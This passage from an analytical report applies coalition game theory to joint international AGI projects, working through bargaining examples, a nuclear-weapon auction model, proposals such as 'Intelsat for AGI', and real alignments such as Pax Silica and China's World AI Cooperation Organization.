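An even split between the two sides is close to the extended Shapley values, which give the pair about 49 to 51. But merging accounts for only part of the difference between 84 and 50. If B and C could commit to giving A a single answer, but would still race separately if they refused, A would have to offer them 20 instead of 16. If they could also race as one program, A would have to offer 30. The remaining 20 comes from the assumption that A can no longer make a final offer and has to share the gain. A merger makes this more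 likely, because A then has no one else to bargain with, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Payments from buyers who get nothing

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. By one estimate, a working nuclear arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. Russia and the United States had no use for these old weapons but were afraid that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and received large payments. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and President Clinton added an extra $200 million. Russia was thought to have canceled debts worth about $900 million.

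Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, used this case to introduce a theory of auctions in which a sale to one buyer harms others. The seller can't force anybody to take part or to pay. But a buyer who stays away can still suffer from a sale to someone else, since buyers cannot "escape to the moon". The seller therefore announces that if a buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to whichever other buyer would harm it most. Each buyer will pay to avoid this, and if all the values and harms are known,

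highest revenue = sum of the buyers' worst possible losses + net gain from the best sale

The net gain from a sale is the object's value to the buyer minus the losses of all the other buyers. If every sale has a negative net gain, the last term is 0 and the seller keeps the object.

In the following invented auction, Q and R each value a weapon at 30. P has no use for it and takes part only to influence who gets it.

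| Buyer | Value of the weapon | Loss if Q gets it | Loss if R gets it | Payment if it goes to R | Payment if nobody gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Q | 30 | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 30 | 10 | – | 40 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 70 | 60 |

A sale to R has a net gain of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10. The worst losses add up to 60, so the seller can earn 10 + 60 = 70. R pays 30 for the weapon and 10 to keep it away from Q. P pays 30 to have the weapon go to R instead of Q, which reduces its loss from 40 to 10. Q pays nothing, since a sale to R is its worst case. An ordinary auction between Q and R would raise only 40, and P would pay nothing.

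Now suppose that P would lose 30, instead of 10, if R got the weapon. P would pay only 10 for a sale to R, and the seller's revenue from that sale would fall to 50. The seller can earn 60 by selling to nobody and charging each buyer to avoid the outcome it fears most.

All three buyers take part voluntarily, and each ends up no better off than in its worst case. If they all stayed away, the seller would keep the weapon and nobody would lose or pay anything. But a boycott isn't stable, because Q or R could buy the weapon for slightly less than 30. Buyers who can pay each other can usually reach an agreement that makes them better off, Jehiel and colleagues show, unless one of them values the object very highly. But Jehiel and colleagues doubted that the United States could credibly pay every potential buyer of fissionable material not to buy.

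The results are weaker if the seller doesn't know what the buyers want or fear. In one example, two buyers each know how much they value the object and how much harm they would do to the other by owning it. Each amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller sets a minimum price of 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no externalities, because selling less often lets it charge more to those who don't win. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 3/8. But the seller can no longer tell exactly when a sale does more harm than good, so it sometimes sells when it shouldn't or keeps the object when it should sell.

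### Is a deal fair because nobody refuses it?

Under the divide-and-conquer offer, the joint project raises the total by 40 compared with a three-way race. A's share rises by 44, from 40 to 84, while B gains almost nothing and C loses almost 4. C signs voluntarily because 6 is the best it can get once B has signed, but it would have been better off if A had never made any offers. Similarly, in the auction, P agrees to pay 40 because it would lose just as much by refusing.

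The division of 84, 10 and 6 isn't in the core, because B and C could get 30 by leaving together. It lasts only while they can't act as a pair. A division of 70, 15 and 15 is in the core, but being in the core doesn't make a division fair. A gets 30 more than in a three-way race, while B and C get only 5 more each.

One could defend A's large share on the grounds that A is stronger, since it has half the compute and would win two thirds of all three-way races that don't end in disaster. B and C could earn at most 30 without A, so A adds 70 to the joint project. This argument could justify a share of up to 70, but the other 14 of A's 84 depends on B and C responding separately.

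Changing the leader shows how much of the leader's share comes from making the offers. B has a quarter of the compute and adds only 46 to the joint project, since A and C could earn 54 without it. Yet B keeps 60 if it makes the divide-and-conquer offer, and A gets just over 30. As the strongest program, A may be the only one with the means to organize a joint project, and it may have to pay for the negotiations and bear the risk that they fail. These would be good reasons to reward A for leading, but the size of the reward should depend on those expenses and risks, which the fallbacks of B and C don't measure.

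In the tradition of Coase, as Ray describes it, when people can make side payments, their bargaining power typically affects only how they divide the gains. Every negotiation in the table for A, B and C produces the same project worth 100, whether A gets 50 or 88, so efficiency doesn't determine how they divide it.

### When does the deal unravel?

A divide-and-conquer offer depends on A keeping its promise to B. Once C has signed, B's fallback also drops to 6, so if A can reopen the terms, it can cut B's payment from 10 to just over 6. If B foresees this, it will want the money in advance. B would value a promised share of a future prize much less, particularly if no court could enforce the promise.

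Later deals can also reduce the value of what a member has already bought. In an example of Segal's, a supplier sells to two competing firms, and the price their customers pay is 1 minus the total quantity. The supplier and the firms earn the most together when the total is 1/2, so suppose they plan for each firm to buy 1/4, which would make the customer price 1/2. Once the first firm has bought its 1/4, the supplier and the second firm can earn the most together by trading 3/8 instead. The customer price then falls to 3/8, and the first firm's revenue is a quarter lower than planned. A member of a joint AGI project who accepted a share of the profits would run a similar risk if the leader could later make separate deals with others.

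The seller of a weapon also has a commitment problem. After collecting 60 for not selling, it could still offer the weapon to Q or R. Buyers who expect this will pay less. Ukraine could make a credible promise because it was dismantling its missiles. An AGI program can't dismantle what its researchers know, so it would have more trouble convincing others that it had permanently given up an option.

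New programs can also destabilize the agreement. Suppose D, with 1 unit of compute, appears after A has signed B for 10 and C for 6. If B and C can still leave, they can join D. The three would have 3 units against A's 2 and be worth 60 × 9/13 = 41.5, whereas B and C could get only 30 by leaving together before D appeared. C also has a reason to leave without B, because C and D are worth 18.5 as a pair against A and B, while C's payment and D's worth on its own add up to only 9.5.

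Members might not need a new partner, because B and C could answer A's offers separately and then get to know each other inside the project. If they can later leave as a pair, A will have to pay them at least 30 together to stay, which leaves it at most 70. To keep 84, A therefore has to restrict joint exits as well as individual ones.

The agreement could also fail because the offers are too low. A government might well refuse 6 out of 100 even if it expected to do worse by staying out, much as some of Kimbrough and Sheremeta's students turned down good offers.

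If the parties can leave the negotiations for good, a partial agreement may never grow into a full one. Bloch and Gomes give an example in which three players can earn 10 together. Once two of them have united, the pair gets 9 if only it leaves, the third player gets 2 if only it leaves, and each side loses 1 if both leave. Each side sometimes leaves in the hope that the other will stay. On average, the pair gets 8.42 and the third player 0.54, so they lose about a tenth of what they could have earned together. The players still usually start by forming a pair, because the pair is in such a strong position against the third player.

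## What do proposals for joint AGI projects assume about those left out?

People who propose joint AGI projects usually name the members, and some specify each member's share to the percentage point. They say much less about how the countries left out would organize. One can read each proposal as a statement about an embedded coalition, because it groups some players and assumes how the rest will be arranged. None of the proposals below uses partition functions, so this reading is this report's interpretation.

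The most detailed plan, from Forethought, would give the United States 52% of the equity. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, has estimated what it would cost other democracies to build a frontier model without the United States. A proposed treaty among middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI of their own, would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Another plan would leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy.

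| Plan | Who is in | Who is out | What outsiders are expected to do | How members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and chip-industry countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | Countries that don't buy in | Stop training frontier models, or lose AI-related trade | US 52%, other founders 15%, countries that stop 10%, buyers 23% |
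| Allied frontier model | Ideally the EU, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan | The US and China | The US tries to prevent it | No formula; treasuries split the cost |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Middle powers | The superpowers, at first | Give in to pressure and join | No prize to divide |
| Companies open to all investors | Anyone who buys shares | Anyone who doesn't | Invest, though some may also run rival programs | In proportion to shares |

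### Paying outsiders to stop

Under MacAskill's plan, a country that agrees to stop training frontier models is "in good standing". It gets cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that AI won't threaten its sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10%. A country that refuses gets none of this. The plan leaves Taiwan out as a founder so that China can join more easily later, and leaves China out because MacAskill presumes the United States would not accept it.

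The offer goes to each country separately. To see how rival programs might respond, let A in the three-program example be the joint project, with B and C outside it. If B and C both stop racing, A is worth 100, and B and C get 5 each from the reserved equity. If only B stops, A and C race with strengths of 4 and 1, so C is worth 60 × 1/5 = 12. That is more than the 10 C gets when all three race, because B has withdrawn its compute. If B had joined A instead, C would get only 6.

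Paying rivals to stop therefore has a positive externality, while absorbing them has a negative one. A program that is offered payment to stop has a reason to let the others accept and keep going itself. C will stop when B does only if the trade and other benefits it would otherwise lose are worth at least 7 to it. If B and C unite, they are worth 30, so together they must stand to lose at least 20. Losing these benefits would probably also hurt them less than it would hurt either alone, since they could still trade with each other. The offer is much more attractive to most countries, because they have no frontier program to give up.

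### Fixed shares against united rivals

If B and C refuse, the project's worth depends on whether they unite, but its equity table stays the same.

| Holder | Equity | Worth if B and C race separately | Worth if B and C unite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading founder | 52% | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Other founders | 15% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Buyers | 23% | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
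| Total | 100% | 40 | 30 |

Everyone loses a quarter. Investors who expect B and C to unite will pay less for the 23%, so the project may also raise less money just as it faces a stronger rival.

The proportions can also cause trouble. Suppose the other founders, acting as a group, supply 0.2 of the project's 2 units of compute. If they defected to B while C stayed separate, B's side would gain 5.2, which is less than the 6 the founders already receive, so B couldn't tempt them away. If B and C have merged, the same defection is worth 5.9 to B and C, and the founders' equity has fallen by a quarter, to 4.5. To keep them, the leader would have to raise their share from 15% to about 20%.

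MacAskill advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. If A now stands for the United States, and B and C for its potential partners, this is the merger that raised B and C's joint share from 12–20 to 30–50. The split in the equity table would cancel much of that gain. If the founders kept all the equity and divided it 52 to 15, A would get 77.6 of the 100 and its partners 22.4, less than the 30 they could get by leaving together. But America's real partners have far less than half of the compute, and much of their leverage comes from making chip equipment.

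The partners could threaten to withhold that equipment, sell it to China, or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European consortium that became Boeing's main competitor. MacAskill suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what the project did and would give up little by agreeing. This is reasonable if the partners ask for 15%, but they would need more credible threats to ask for 30%.

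### A project without the United States

Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. The United States could refuse to export them, cut off the American coding agents that AI researchers rely on, or retaliate with tariffs. The allies could respond by threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

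In the three-program example, B and C bring their own compute. In Leicht's plan, they would have to buy much of it from A's companies, so A could reduce the worth of BC before the race began. A could also break up the coalition, and Leicht expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer separate deals with Washington. Suppose B and C plan to split their 30 equally, 15 each. A is worth 30 against BC, while A and C together are worth 54, so A could pay C 16 and keep 38, leaving B with 6. B could offer C more, since C is worth 24 to each of them, but then B and C would no longer be splitting equally.

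The treaty against superintelligence would use isolation to put pressure on nonmembers. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware, refuse AI services from nonmembers, and move toward a full embargo on any state that kept doing dangerous research. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defense. The treaty would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% each of the world's GDP and population, so no member would have to confront a superpower while the group was still small.

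As more countries signed, those outside would lose more trade. The treaty would deliberately create this negative externality in the hope that superpowers would eventually join rather than be the last ones outside. This strategy depends on the superpowers remaining separate. Two superpowers that traded with each other would be much harder to isolate, and sanctioning both would give them a reason to cooperate.

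Opening AGI companies to foreign investors would make exclusion less harmful. If C owned 20% of both A and B, their merger would still cut the worth of C's program from 10 to 6. But A and B would gain the 4 that C loses, and C's share of that gain would be 0.8, so its net loss would be 3.2. The externality would disappear only if C owned all of A and B. The plan's supporters accept that China might run a separate program even if it held shares in American companies, because of what AGI could mean for national security.

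### What do two players leave out?

Formal models of AGI geopolitics often have only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

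An earlier RAND paper gives a simple formula for when two countries race. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear the same cost from the extra danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

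(0.5 − x) × (payoff for being first − payoff for being second) > cost of the danger

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the danger harms each country by less than 12, both accelerate, although both would do better at the baseline. If the harm is greater, both may hold back, but both may also accelerate, because once one country has made AGI more dangerous, the other adds no further danger by following.

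A two-player model can explain why rivals race, but it cannot represent externalities between coalitions, because there are never two outsiders who could merge. The modeler also has to decide in advance which side everyone else is on. Let A be the United States, B its allies and C China. Treating the allies as part of the American side fixes the partition at AB against C, with worths of 54 and 6. If the allies joined China instead, the two sides would be worth 30 each. The allies decide which side gets 24 of the 60, but the two-player model doesn't treat them as a separate player.

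An essay in Forethought's newsletter bases a strategy for middle powers on this choice. It advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China in exchange for access to frontier AI, and to be willing to side with China if the United States refuses. It advises against building their own frontier models because catching up would be so hard. In this strategy, B's bargaining power comes from being able to join either side, whereas in Leicht's plan it comes from uniting with other middle powers. The two strategies are hard to combine, since each ally that makes its own deal weakens the coalition for the others.

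### How have states grouped themselves so far?

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). The European Commission announced in June 2026 that the EU had joined (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as a political and material perimeter around the semiconductor industry.

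On November 15, the United States and nine partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, AI adoption and technology security.

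The number of signatories may have grown from 7 to 25 because staying out gets worse as others join, or because signing requires very little of members. In March, the US State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it the government had appropriated or spent. Even the full amount would be 1/2,000 of Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier model.

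China is organizing as well. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on practical partnerships and helping poorer countries build capacity.

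The growth of both groups in the same year doesn't show that outsiders are uniting against an American bloc, as the merger expectation predicts, because the two may have grown independently. Chinese state media have not presented it that way either. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" and warns that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. It calls for open cooperation and doesn't mention a rival alliance.

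Neither group is a merger like the one in the three-program example, because its members are not pooling compute to train one frontier model. China's partners may bring it markets and diplomatic support, but those that Xinhua names are far from the frontier of AI, so a coalition of 38 countries could be barely stronger in the race than China alone.

Europe has gone further in pooling resources. EU members share supercomputers, research programs and an AI law. The British policy institute Chatham House still expects that the EU will not become a frontier AI leader, and notes that its members depend heavily on American companies for cloud services and frontier models. It sees the main value of pooling as defensive, because a group is harder to isolate or coerce than a single country. The EU also belongs to Pax Silica, so it is a poor example of outsiders uniting against the United States.

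### Can anyone estimate the worths?

To fill in the table for a real race, one would need at least the following.

| Input | Current evidence | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimates for individual data centers | How much each country would commit to a joint project |
| Capability | Comparisons of released models | How a lagging program would do if the leader cut off its access |
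| Returns to pooling | Theories of contests | How much stronger two frontier programs become by merging |
| Danger of a race | Assumptions from 0.15 to 0.75 in published models | How the danger changes between two racers and three |
| Danger of a joint project | An assumed 5.8% when developers follow a common rule | Whether merging programs makes development safer |

Compute is the easiest to observe, because it takes chips and large data centers. But even an exact figure for compute wouldn't settle the chance of winning, which also depends on how strength grows with compute. In a race between two programs, suppose one has a tenth as much compute as the other. The smaller program would win 9% of the time if strength were proportional to compute, but 1% of the time if it were proportional to compute squared. Compute may also be a poor guide to capability. In June, Leicht estimated that the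 closest followers were only about four months behind. Followers can learn from the leader's released models, so a small lag doesn't show how they would do without that access.

The returns to pooling are harder to estimate because no two states have merged frontier AI programs. Mergers between companies might offer some evidence, but a merged company can put everyone under one management, which states in a joint project would struggle to do. Results from bigger training runs show what more compute can do for one program, but they don't account for the secrecy, duplicated work and quarrels of two programs that merge.

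The danger of a race probably matters most. In the three-program example, changing this danger scales the worth of every coalition except the grand coalition. The table shows how much the joint project must be worth at each level of danger for a stable division to exist.

| Danger of a race | Total worth of a race | Smallest worth needed, merger expectation | Smallest worth needed, singleton expectation |
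|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 69 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 28.8 | 29.2 |

Changing the belief about outsiders moves the threshold by less than 1.5 points, while changing the danger of a race moves it by about 70. At a danger of 0.15, a joint project with even a 3% risk of its own would be worth 97, and no division of that worth would be stable. At 0.75, a project that failed more than two thirds of the time could still have a stable division. People who disagree about whether a joint project can be stable may mostly disagree about how dangerous a race is.

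For the nine founders of MacAskill's project, the model would need a separate danger value for each number of racers from two to nine, and nobody has data for any of them. A sensible way to use the model would be to try a wide range of values and see which conclusions hold throughout. For instance, if B and C gain by uniting at every plausible return to pooling, A shouldn't count on their staying apart.

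### Are states the right players?

A partition function treats each player as a single decision maker, and Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that governments guide what their companies do. But *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A government can sign an agreement and still be unable to deliver the land. Similarly, the US State Department can announce a fund, but it needs Congress to pay for it.

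Treating a divided country as one player can overstate its strength. Suppose A is really two companies that each have 1 unit of compute and refuse to merge. If B and C also race separately, there are four equal programs worth 15 each, so A's two companies are worth 30 together instead of 40. If B and C unite, A's companies are worth 10 each, or 20 together instead of 30. By this measure, a country with several leading AI companies would be weaker than its total compute suggests, unless its government could make them cooperate.

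Outsiders can take advantage of such divisions. Leicht advises middle powers to sign data center contracts directly with American AI companies. If Washington later tried to cut off access to frontier models, the companies would lobby for an exception to protect their own investments. A partition function that treats the United States as one player can't represent this strategy.

Partitions also put each player in exactly one coalition, while real memberships overlap. The EU belongs to Pax Silica and also pools resources of its own. Chatham House describes a hedging strategy, suited to countries such as Japan and Singapore, in which a government buys AI from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. Such a country doesn't fit in a single coalition. One could model it as several players, one for each activity, but the same government would still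 control them all.

### Can members share control?

Members can transfer profits to one another through equity, but control is harder to divide, as the voting rules in MacAskill's plan show. The United States would have 52% of the equity and could decide most questions alone. In voting, the Shapley value measures how often a member's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. By this measure, the United States would have all of the power over ordinary decisions and the other founders would have none.

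Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If only the nine founders vote, the United States has 78% of the votes, so it needs the support of five of the other eight, and they cannot pass a decision without it. If the founders join a coalition one at a time, the United States is decisive when at least five others have already joined, which happens in four of its nine possible positions. Its 52% of equity therefore gives it 4/9, or 44%, of the power over these decisions, compared with 100% over another kind. Each of the other founders has about 7% of the power over major decisions.

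Money might compensate a country for having little say over ordinary products, but it is hard to see how it could compensate a country that feared losing its independence, especially since the payer could later take the money back. The essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes designing superintelligence to refuse to help one country crush another. This would protect members without dividing control among them, but the leading country would have to give up the ability to change its mind. The essay acknowledges that this commitment would be very difficult to verify and might seem insane to the United States.

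### What if the winner doesn't take all?

AI companies may capture only part of the gains from AGI. Using it will take factories, expert knowledge, physical labor and trusted suppliers, most of which are outside the United States, and competition among AI companies could keep prices low. For these reasons, the newsletter essay suggests that middle powers might remain prosperous as long as they have access to frontier AI. If only 40 of the prize of 100 depended on who won, and the rest were divided in fixed shares, A would lose 4 instead of 10 when B and C merged. Abraham and colleagues also raise the possibility of a second-mover advantage, where followers benefit so much from the leader's work that being second is better than being first. There would then be little reason to race and less reason to worry about being left out.

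In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They also argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the others to do the same.

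A state that expects to lose everything might not accept a poor chance of winning. MacAskill lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and even war among the threats that countries could make against a solo American project. Suppose that A and B unite against C, and that C can raise the danger of the race from 0.4 to 0.6 by attacking their data centers. The worth of AB would fall by 18, from 54 to 36, and that of C by 2, from 6 to 4. United rivals with 30 at stake would have much more to lose from such an attack, so a weak state that nobody has invited to join may be the most dangerous outsider.
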